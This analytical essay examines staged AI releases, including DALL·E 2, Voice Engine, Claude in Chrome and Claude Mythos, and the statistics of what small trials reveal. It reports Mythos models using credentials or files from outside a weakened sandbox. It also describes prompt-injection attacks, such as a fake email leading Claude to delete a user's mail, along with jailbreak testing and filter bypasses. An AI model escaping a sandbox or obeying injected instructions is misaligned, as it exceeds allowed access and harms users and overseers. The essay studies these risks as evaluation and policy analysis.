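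The July step is harder to attribute to competition. Midjourney had opened only eight days earlier, and OpenAI could hardly have built a payment system and revised its safeguards in that time. OpenAI might have anticipated the opening, because Midjourney had already been running an invitation-only test. But the paid beta also makes sense as an ordinary commercial launch, since OpenAI had a long waitlist and needed money for the computing power to serve the people on it.

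OpenAI's lifting of the ban on faces could support either explanation. It came after OpenAI had watched a much larger group of users for two months, but also four weeks after Stable Diffusion had made the ban easy to avoid. I think competition and demand probably explain how fast OpenAI widened access, and that what it had learned from users shaped the rules at each step.

The leak of Stable Diffusion's weights probably mattered less than the planned release that followed. A leaked model would have competed less strongly with OpenAI than a published one, since businesses could not safely build products on a stolen copy. Solaiman concludes that a developer who releases a system in stages has to guard against leaks in the meantime.

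Google faced the same rivals but kept its image generator, Imagen, closed after announcing it in May 2022, while the other three became public. Solaiman uses Imagen as an example of a fully closed system. DALL·E 2 therefore reached the public before Imagen, as the first-step view predicts. But OpenAI was a young company with access to sell, while Google had a large business and a reputation to protect, and that could explain the difference even if the preview had no effect. Imagen also shows that competition alone was not enough to open a system, even in the market where it was fiercest.

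### A public model with one function held back

OpenAI used Voice Engine in public products for six months before announcing the model by name. It developed the model in late 2022 and used it for ChatGPT's voice mode from September 2023, as it later explained in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). In November 2023 it added a text-to-speech service for developers, with six preset voices based on short recordings by professional actors.

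Voice Engine learns how different people sound when reading aloud by training on speech paired with transcripts. To imitate someone new, it needs only a 15-second sample and a transcript of it. It starts with random noise and gradually removes the noise until the result sounds like that person reading a new text. It needs no extra training for each voice, so a preset voice and a clone of a relative's voice differ technically only in whose recording is used.

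Many people were therefore already hearing Voice Engine when the "preview" began. OpenAI still had to decide whether customers could supply their own recordings.

It had been testing this privately since late 2023, and on 29 March 2024 it described five of the partners in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024):

- Age of Learning, an education company, used Voice Engine for children's lessons.
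- HeyGen translated videos while keeping the speaker's own voice and accent.
- Dimagi built tools that gave community health workers spoken feedback in languages such as Swahili.
- Livox offered people who cannot speak a more natural voice for their communication devices.
- Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech because of a brain tumour. They used the sound from a video she had recorded for a school project.

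The Japan Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had planned to let as many as 100 developers use Voice Engine through an application process, but limited it to about ten after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers. According to All Global News' *OpenAI Voice Cloning Tool*, an unsigned summary of a TechCrunch report, a draft announcement had set the launch for 7 March, and OpenAI had set prices of $15 or $30 per million characters of text, depending on quality.

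If the account of the prices is right, Voice Engine is a difficult case for the first-step view, because preparing for a wider release did not make it hard to refuse. OpenAI had a working product, early customers and a price list, and still cut the next stage of the release by about nine-tenths.

The decision fits the learning view only loosely. OpenAI changed its plan in response to what it heard, but it reported hearing advice from outside and did not describe any harm found in the test. The test was also badly suited to finding harm. OpenAI had picked developers it trusted, and its terms barred them from letting individual users create their own voices, so fraudsters had little chance to misuse the tool.

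The partners also had to obtain each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. OpenAI watermarked the audio to trace clips to their source, and monitored use. Before any broad release, it also wanted a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

OpenAI had never been this definite about GPT-2. But it could meet these conditions by building the two safeguards, whatever happened in the preview. It also left open whether it would then go ahead, writing that it would decide "whether and how" to deploy the technology at scale.

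### Custom voices by late 2026

OpenAI also limited the spoken output of its newer models to preset voices. These included GPT-4o, announced in May 2024, which can produce speech directly, and the speech models released in March 2025. In *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025), however, OpenAI said it was exploring ways for developers to bring their own voices. The Decoder wrote that GPT-4o's abilities appeared to have replaced Voice Engine by then.

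A year after the announcement, Livox's chief executive told TechCrunch that OpenAI had not charged his company or mentioned any plan to release Voice Engine publicly, according to a summary by All Global News. Livox had not put the model into a product because the model needed an internet connection and many of Livox's users did not have a reliable one.

Voice cloning returned in December 2025 as Custom Voices, a feature for selected business customers. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" but said that OpenAI would limit the feature to eligible customers to keep its use safe. Interested companies had to contact OpenAI's sales staff, and they still had to in September 2026, when OpenAI released a new voice model to developers (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

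OpenAI's developer guide requires an approved customer to upload two recordings of the person whose voice is being copied. In the first, the person reads a fixed consent sentence in one of a set list of languages. The second is a voice sample of up to 60 seconds, and the voices in the two recordings must match. An organisation can make at most 20 voices this way.

The consent recording serves much the same purpose as the speaker check that OpenAI had asked for in 2024. It would stop someone from cloning a politician's voice from a televised speech, unless they could also get the politician to read the sentence or fake the recording convincingly. The guide does not mention a list of prominent voices. OpenAI may have less need for one while every customer goes through its sales team, but it would need one if it ever opened voice cloning to everyone.

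The Voice Engine preview did lead to some wider access, as more organisations can probably clone voices with OpenAI's technology now than in 2024, though the company gives no number. Access is still limited to a tier of organisations, and after more than two years OpenAI has announced no date for opening it to the public. DALL·E 2 went from preview to public access in six months.

### Why rivals did not force cloning open

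Fortune (2024) noted that several start-ups already sold voice cloning when OpenAI announced Voice Engine, and ElevenLabs was probably the best known. By 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was offering customers voice clones made from a recording of up to two minutes. OpenAI has still kept Voice Engine limited, which suggests that the availability of substitutes is not enough to make a developer open its system.

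OpenAI said it limited the release because of the danger of misuse. Two months before the preview, voters in New Hampshire had received robocalls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary, and the authorities were investigating when OpenAI made its announcement. OpenAI said the risks were "especially top of mind in an election year." Concern about the election helps explain why OpenAI cut back its plans in March 2024, but not why it waited until 13 months after the November presidential election to sell custom voices to anyone.

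Concerns about fraud and consent remain after an election is over. Some banks accepted a customer's voice as proof of identity, so a good clone could be used to get into an account. OpenAI urged banks to phase out this practice. A fake picture of someone's face can humiliate them or mislead the public, but it is less likely to give a thief access to their savings. That may be part of why OpenAI allowed face editing after two months but has restricted voice cloning for years.

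When other companies sell similar tools, withholding a system can do less for the public without making release any safer for the company. Keeping Voice Engine back may well have protected hardly anybody, since a swindler could go to another company. But if someone had used it for fraud, OpenAI would have faced the lawsuits and headlines, and the existence of similar tools would not have been much of a defence.

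OpenAI probably also gave up only modest revenue by keeping Voice Engine small. It could sell speech with preset voices to any developer, and it could later offer custom voices to large customers through its sales staff. It would have lost sales to smaller customers who wanted a cloned voice, but we do not know how much those were worth. With DALL·E 2, OpenAI had no comparable product to sell instead, and people waiting for access could use Midjourney.

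Newer models may explain why the name Voice Engine disappeared, since OpenAI had little reason to launch an old model once GPT-4o could speak. But OpenAI restricted voice cloning in the newer models too, so their arrival doesn't explain why cloning stayed restricted. For its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI still had testers try voice cloning and impersonation on its latest voice models without the usual outside filters, and it reported that the models complied with its policies by default.

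I think the most important difference between the two systems is how easily OpenAI could separate the dangerous use from the rest. Most people who wanted DALL·E 2 did not need it to depict a real person, so OpenAI could block that, open everything else and relax the rule later. It did something similar when it released preset voices. But a customer who wants to clone a voice needs the same function as a scammer, and OpenAI can only tell them apart by checking who they are and whether the speaker agreed.

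The two cases therefore count against any simple rule about whether limited releases lead to wider ones. Voice Engine began with a limited release and, despite competition, never reached the public as a cloning tool. DALL·E 2 opened quickly under similar conditions, and competition probably helped.

OpenAI has since offered more voices without widening access to cloning. On 16 October 2026, according to its *Changelog*, it let all API customers create a voice from a written description, such as a warm adult voice with an unhurried delivery. They don't need a recording or approval from the sales team, but OpenAI forbids them to ask for an imitation of a named person. A company that only wants a distinctive voice for its phone line therefore no longer has a reason to clone one.

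## Claude in Chrome: what a small trial can show about a large release

OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to the public without publishing a rate of misuse. Anthropic published more about Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that lets its Claude models read web pages, click, type and fill in forms for the user. Anthropic measured one danger several times as it expanded access from 1,000 users to every paying subscriber, which makes the extension a good test of the learning view.

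The danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the AI follows them as if they came from the user. In one of Anthropic's tests, a fake email claimed that the user needed to delete messages for security reasons. Claude read it while going through the inbox and deleted the user's emails without asking.

### From 1,000 subscribers to every paid plan

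According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, the trial began with 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of the company's more expensive plans. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) describe the later steps that year, and its *Claude in Chrome is generally available* covers the 2026 release.

| Date | Who could use it | What else changed | Successful attacks in Anthropic's tests, with safeguards |
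|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First release | 11.2% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks, which continue when the user switches tabs | No new figure |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone else on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs at once | No new figure |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and whole plans carried out on one approval | 1.4% with the best model, on a new test |
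| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | Recorded workflows and a link to Anthropic's coding tool | No new figure |
| 2026 | All paid plans, no longer as a beta | Claude acts without approval for each step | 0% to 0.3% with recent models, on a harder test |

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists only paid plans, so the extension has not reached people who use Claude for free. Anthropic gave the agent more freedom at almost every step of the release, so users never tested quite the same product that the next group got. The default model also changed twice during the autumn of 2025.

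At launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and couldn't see how such an agent would be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He also noted that Anthropic had measured that rate in an autonomous mode it did not recommend, and that by default users had to approve risky actions. By 2026 automatic approval was the default, though users could switch it off. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* adds that Claude still asks before some irreversible or costly actions, such as purchases, and that the safeguards cannot eliminate the risk.

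### Three tests and no threshold

The falling percentages come from three different tests, so they don't form a single trend. In August 2025, Anthropic used 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, and 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without the new safeguards. In November, it used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts at each task environment. The 2026 test used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses.

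The November results are the best evidence for the learning view, because Anthropic ran the same attacker against the old and new safeguards. The attacker's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 10.7% to 2.0%. It was 1.4% against the newer Opus 4.5 with the new safeguards, and 2.4% against Haiku 4.5, the extension's default model since October. Anthropic had waited eight weeks after the previous step, the longest gap of 2025, and said these improvements had informed its decision to let in all Max subscribers.

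In the harder test, Anthropic tried the new attacks on Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards of November 2025, and 16.7% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded, compared with 1.4% in the November result. Without those safeguards the figure was 17.6%, so they had stopped very few of the new attacks. The comparison with November is inexact because Anthropic had also changed the grading and the model's settings, but a twelvefold gap suggests that the November safeguards worked mainly against attacks Anthropic already knew about.

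Anthropic had opened the extension to all paid plans in December with roughly this level of protection. It doesn't say when it first ran the harder test, so we can't tell whether it knew how weak the protection was when it widened access.

The later models did much better. Anthropic combined detectors that scan web content with a second system that checks each action against the user's request. With both in place, no attack in the harder test succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic retired its original test because the attack success rate had also reached 0%, so the new result may mean only that this test needs replacing too.

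Although the improvement was real, Anthropic did not publish a threshold before any of these steps, so nobody outside the company could have known what result would have stopped the next one. In August 2025 it wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available, but gave no number. Three weeks later it let in ten times as many people without reporting a new rate. In November it wrote that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk" in the same post that explained the expansion to all Max subscribers. For the December step it cited months of real-world testing.

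The posts announcing these steps also did not report how many attacks users had met in practice. The trial probably taught Anthropic something, since the company trains Claude on attacks collected partly by monitoring real use. But its published case for widening access rests on laboratory tests, and it is unclear how much a trial with few or no attacks could have added.

### What a clean trial rules out

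Suppose that nobody reports an incident in a trial of n tasks, and that each task independently has the same chance p of going wrong. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. By the usual convention, we rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the solution of

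(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 3/n.

In an invented example, a developer gives a browser agent to 1,000 users, who each set it 20 tasks a day for 90 days. All 1.8 million tasks finish without an incident. The upper bound on the incident rate is then 3 in 1.8 million, or one in 600,000 tasks. The developer next opens the agent to 10 million people, who set it 200 million tasks a day. At the upper bound, there would be about 330 incidents a day.

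The true number could still be zero, but the trial can't show whether it is zero or 330. To bring the bound down to one incident a day, the developer would need 600 million tasks without an incident, which would take the original 1,000 users 82 years.

The same arithmetic is a good reason to widen access gradually. After n tasks without an incident, the next k × n tasks should produce at most about 3k incidents on average. If the developer expands from 1,000 users to 10,000 for another 90 days, that bound is about 30 incidents, compared with 30,000 if it expands to 10 million. If the 10,000 users also have no incidents, the bound for everyone else falls by a factor of more than ten. Anthropic's second step was about the right size by this reasoning, but it lasted only 13 days before the rest of the waitlist got access.

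### Why the bound is too hopeful

The calculation assumes that later users will resemble the first ones and face the same dangers. Anthropic looked for trusted testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups and advised them to start with websites they trusted. It also blocked some high-risk categories of site, including financial services. These precautions were sensible, but they made a trial without incidents less informative about later users. The same problem applies, perhaps more strongly, to the partner companies that Anthropic selected for Claude Mythos Preview.

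The 1.8 million tasks are also not independent trials, because they came from only 1,000 people. Someone who uses the agent safely on Monday will probably use it safely on Tuesday. If the danger depends mostly on who the user is and which sites they visit, the trial is closer to 1,000 observations. The bound is then 3 in 1,000 users, so up to 30,000 people among 10 million could be affected.

The biggest problem is that attackers respond to the size of the release. Hardly anyone will bother to plant instructions for an agent with 1,000 users, but an agent with 10 million is worth the trouble. A prompt injection does harm only if a task encounters it and the attack works. Suppose only one task in a million encounters an attack during the invented trial, and attacks work 11.2% of the time, as in Anthropic's first test. The trial's 1.8 million tasks would then encounter about two attacks, and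 there is an 82% chance that none would do harm.

Now suppose attackers arrive after the wide release and target one task in 10,000. Out of 200 million daily tasks, 20,000 will be attacked and about 2,240 will go wrong, nearly seven times what the bound allowed. The agent is no weaker than it was in the trial, which was clean mostly because there were no attackers.

Anthropic was therefore right to attack its own product in the laboratory instead of relying on a trial with few attacks, which can barely measure how often attacks work. The laboratory tests can measure that, but they can't show how often users will encounter attacks after a wide release or what new attacks people will invent.

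The value of a clean record also depends on how many incidents the monitoring catches. An agent might forward confidential emails and then finish the task as asked, so the user sees nothing to report. If monitoring catches one incident in ten, the bound in the example rises from 330 a day to 3,300. People inside a company can still come to treat a long period without detected incidents as proof of safety, which sociologists call normalisation of deviance.

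### Forecasting failures from near misses

A developer can learn more from a small trial by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model's answers vary, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They measure it even for requests the model refused on the first try.

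They then look at how this probability rises among the riskiest requests. With 1,000 test requests, a developer can compare the riskiest 1% with the riskiest 0.1% and use the trend to predict the probability for the riskiest 0.001%, which would turn up about once in 100,000 requests.

To do this, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores

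log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to where S equals 1/n. The score there is their forecast for the riskiest of n requests.

They tested this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude wrote the requests. They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. But some misses must have been very large, because the average error was a factor of about 50.

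The method also shows how small risks add up when people can keep trying. By the 3/n rule in reverse, if a request has one chance in 10,000 of producing harmful instructions, someone who sends it 30,000 times has about a 95% chance of getting them.

Jones and colleagues drew their test requests and later requests from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model. They suggest a beta test could supply representative requests, though a trial with vetted users may not. They also propose monitoring the highest elicitation probability after release and forecasting how long it will stay low. A developer could use that forecast to set a rule for when to stop widening access. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, but no such forecast appears in the posts announcing wider access to Claude in Chrome.

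Later work has found a case where the method underestimates risk. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that a small sample may lack a rare kind of prompt, and that no method can predict how a model will respond to that kind if the common prompts carry little information about it.

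Their remedy is to retrain the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial tasks, a password game and a small grid world with traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The typical improvement on the toxic prompts was about a factor of three.

Other researchers have worked on measuring rare failures directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling would take too long. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, an event with a chance of one in a million might consist of three stages that each have a chance of one in 100.

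*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from 30% of a set of harmful queries to the other 70%. Predicting a public release is harder. The set consisted of 309 queries in 25 paraphrases each, so many of the "unseen" queries were rewordings of ones already tested, whereas a browser agent released to the public will encounter pages unlike any in its trial.

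### When withdrawal is not an option

Even an informative trial is useful only if someone will act on a bad result. The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this in two periods in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which has not been peer reviewed. In the first period, a regulator either lets a developer release an AI system to everyone or requires a trial with a limited number of users. In the second, it uses the trial's results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal.

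The regulator allows immediate release to everyone if

u − σᵢ² ≥ (N + χ)σₑ²

Here u is the system's value to a user and σᵢ² is the harm the user can expect from it. Each additional user also causes an expected harm of σₑ² to each of the N people in society. The developer suffers that harm too if χ is 1, but not if χ is 0.

If the system fails this test, a trial may still be worthwhile because it might show that the harm is smaller than people feared. A larger trial has a better chance of producing useful information, but the first users add the most to that chance. The best size therefore depends on the value of the information and the harm the trial itself does.

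Guerreiro and colleagues argue against leaving these decisions to the developer, who ignores most of the harm to others and is more optimistic than the public. Making developers pay for damage afterwards doesn't fully solve this, since an optimist expects to pay little. An upfront tax could correct for the optimism only if the regulator knew what developers believed, and developers would have a reason to misreport it. The paper therefore has the regulator limit the trial and decide what follows. With Claude in Chrome, Anthropic ran the trial, judged the results and chose each next step itself.

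The trial is valuable because it lets the regulator release good systems and withdraw bad ones. In another invented example, a system has a 40% chance of benefiting society by 10 and a 60% chance of harming it by 10. Releasing it to everyone would cause an average loss of 2. If a trial reveals which kind it is, the regulator can release the good kind and withdraw the bad one, for an average gain of 4 before subtracting the cost of the trial.

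But suppose that after a bad result the withdrawal happens only with probability q. The average gain is then

4 − 6(1 − q)

This is negative unless q is at least one third. If customers, revenue or politics make withdrawal less likely than that, society is better off refusing the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a release that cannot be reversed. The trial then has no value in their model, and the regulator can only allow or forbid the system at the start. This puts the worry behind the first-step view in economic terms, though the model doesn't measure how often limited releases make withdrawal unlikely.

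Two of the model's assumptions fit Claude in Chrome poorly. The model treats the harm observed in the short run as equal to the long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero. With prompt injection, the observed harm will tend to be lower than the long-run harm because attackers come later. The model also leaves out the possibility of repairing the product. Anthropic improved the extension's safeguards instead of withdrawing it or releasing it unchanged, which shows that a trial can be worth running even if nobody intends to withdraw the product. But repairs protect the next group of users only if the developer delays their access until the repairs work, which requires a standard for what counts as working.

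Anthropic can still withdraw the extension because it hosts the models behind it, but doing so would now cause more disruption. The company has connected the extension to its coding and office tools, and now promotes it as a way for Claude to reach internal dashboards and supplier portals that it can't otherwise use. At the start of September 2025, withdrawing the extension would have inconvenienced only 1,000 volunteers who had signed up for an experiment.

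## Claude Mythos: from fifty organisations to a public version

Claude Mythos, a line of models that Anthropic introduced in 2026, can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled experts. This makes it more of a danger to other people than a browser agent, which mostly harms its own user when it falls for a trick. In April Anthropic gave the first version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Nine weeks later it released a filtered model of the same class to the public.

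### From April to November

Fortune reported on Mythos in March, after Anthropic accidentally made a draft blog post public (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). Shares in several security companies fell by 5% to 11%. On 7 April Anthropic announced the limited release, which it called Project Glasswing. Its partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

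| Date in 2026 | Who gained access to what | Price per million tokens, input and output | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations: Mythos Preview | Free credits, then $25 and $125 | Defenders must act before such abilities spread |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | No change announced | The first group had too few members in power, water, healthcare and similar industries |
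| 9 June | Everyone: Fable 5. Existing partners: Mythos 5 | $10 and $50 | The safeguards are now good enough |
| 21 August | Claude Enterprise customers: code scans by Mythos 5 | Ordinary token charges | Customers can have the results without direct access to the model |
| 1 September | Everyone: Fable 5.1. Vetted partners: Mythos 5.1 | $10 and $50, with reused input 75% cheaper | Better coding and office work at a lower running cost |
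| 6 October | Security teams that apply and qualify: Mythos 5.1, in three tiers | No change announced | Teams can ask for the level of access that suits their work |
| 9 November | Everyone: Fable 5.2. Verified organisations: Mythos 5.2 | $8 and $40 | A more capable, faster and cheaper model |

The September details come from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The White House objected to wider access, and a US government export order later took both June models offline on 12 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

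Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text. A job with a million tokens of input and 200,000 of output would have cost $50 at Mythos Preview's price, $20 at the June price and $16 at the November price. The price cuts also widened access, though Fable 5 still cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

Anthropic staged the release of Fable 5 in a second way, because of limited computing capacity rather than safety concerns. Developers who paid by use had unlimited use from the first day. Subscribers could use it at no extra cost until 22 June. After that, they were to buy credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore it to their plans.

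### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic explained at the launch that separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. The classifiers also check for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. More than 95% of sessions involved no handover to Opus 4.8, and in those Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

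For Glasswing partners, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters. It planned a different exemption for selected biology researchers, who would have the biology and chemistry filters lifted but keep the cybersecurity ones. In July, Anthropic described four categories of cybersecurity request:

- It prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant.
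- It blocks "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. The company expects to do so until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.
- It allows much low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, but blocks a large share of it as a safety margin.
- It means to allow benign work, such as debugging and installing patches.

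OpenAI had to publish a larger model at each step of the GPT-2 release. Anthropic can widen access to Mythos more easily, by admitting more organisations or by moving the boundary between these categories, and it can reverse either change overnight. This also means that only the filters separate the public from the dangerous version.

The filters are meant to stop people from misusing the model and do little about how the model itself behaves. Anthropic later tested several models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public,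 had the same underlying tendencies as the model it had reserved for vetted partners.

The filters also bear directly on the outside-pressure view. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse to find software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find the ones they can. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A technique that made a model reveal Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been dangerous, but it would be harmless today because every scanner detects the flaw.

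The reasoning is sound in each case, but it makes what Fable may do depend on what rivals have released. Every time a competitor publishes a better bug-finder, some of the requests Fable blocks become acceptable under Anthropic's rule. If the competitor followed the same rule, the two companies could take turns loosening their filters, each citing the other's releases. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it compared the full GPT-2 with the model it had released three months earlier.

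### Seven days in June

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, says that a general release would require highly robust safeguards that Anthropic and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop". On 9 June the company released Fable 5 and described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". The launch post mentioned the condition that Anthropic had set in April, but not the 2 June statement.

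Anthropic attributed the safeguards to months of improvement. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them by moving people from other teams. Anthropic must therefore have been well into its preparations when it wrote that nobody had the necessary safeguards.

Journalists have interpreted this sequence in different ways. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* treats the launch as fulfilling a promise, because the 2 June post had also said that Anthropic was working towards general access as quickly as it could. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) presents it as a turnaround, with a public version arriving less than three months after a model for which no existing safeguards were sufficient. Technically, Anthropic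 never released the model it had held back in April, but it described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so the difference between the models offers little reassurance.

The two June statements are easier to reconcile given that Anthropic gave up precision. On 2 June it wrote that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise. For Fable 5 it settled for strong ones. A filter that stops nearly all dangerous requests is much easier to build if it can also stop many harmless ones. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8, and said it had wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards." Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

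That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic wrote on 2 June that nobody could yet reliably prevent misuse. Perhaps the post was already out of date when Anthropic published it. Perhaps the company also applied a looser standard a week later. In the launch post, it wrote that completely preventing the worst jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) was probably impossible. It aimed instead to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. This is a reasonable goal for a hosted model, but a weaker one than the earlier post seemed to require.

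Chris Boehm, a technology executive at the security company Zero Networks, told Help Net Security that part of the motive for the release was "competitive, plain and simple," because being first to sell such a model matters (*Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026). He still approved of the release, arguing that 200 organisations with the capability barely affect the industry, whereas a model that everyone can use on their own code lets defenders work as fast as attackers.

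Fable 5 did not quite give defenders that, because its filters blocked penetration testing and searches for difficult flaws. A small company could use it to write safer code and fix known problems, but not to test its own network by attacking it as a criminal would.

### What outsiders found when they tested the filters

The most serious jailbreaks are universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful requests. Before the launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one and failed. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour of work, then by the 3/n rule the rate could still be as high as one every 333 hours, or roughly what 40 people could put in during a working day. The bounty showed that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but large numbers of criminals might still find one quickly.

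The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic reported this in the launch post and released the model anyway. At the end of June, Anthropic said nobody had yet found a complete universal jailbreak.

Another outside partner tested single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This was the best result, but it came from the easiest test, because a serious attacker would invent new techniques and spread a request over many messages.

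By 12 June, three days after the launch, researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin and had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

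Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after this change. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

This is more evidence than OpenAI published before it opened DALL·E 2, and some of it was unflattering. But nearly all of it reached the public through Anthropic, which had not said in advance what result would stop the launch. The institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak did not stop it, and outsiders can only guess what would have.

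Little of this evidence depended on Project Glasswing. The partners were using Mythos Preview for the work that the public filters would block, so their experience could not show whether the filters would hold. In April, Anthropic had planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous model, from the Opus line. It later noted that Opus 4.6 had no blocking filters for cybersecurity, which implies that some of its successors did. The learning view therefore fits the release of Fable 5 fairly well, except that Anthropic seems to have learned what it needed from another product and from laboratory testing.

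### How much of a head start defenders got

Glasswing gave defenders a useful head start only if they had protection in place before attackers found a substitute and before the public release. Commey's formula, already applied to GPT-2, gives the chance of this:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the defenders' yearly rate, λ the attackers', and τ the window in years.

The public release came 63 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Suppose defenders need three months on average (μ = 4 a year) and attackers need a little over a year (λ = 0.95 a year). The chance that defenders finish first is then about 46%. Doubling the 63-day window would raise it to about 66%, and an unlimited window would raise it to 81%.

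The value of μ is invented, and nobody has measured the real rate for Glasswing. It is the fastest rate in the range Commey tries. At the slowest, defenders take a year on average and have only a 15% chance of finishing within 63 days.

How quickly attackers get similar models matters much less over two months. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. If attackers needed only six months on average, the first figure would fall from 46% to 43%. So a developer that wants a two-month window to be useful should worry mainly about how fast its partners can repair their software.

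The first partners may have done somewhat better than these figures suggest, because many had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. The 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June did worse, because they had at most seven days before the public release and had to meet security requirements before starting. Even at the fast rate, a week gives a chance of about 7%.

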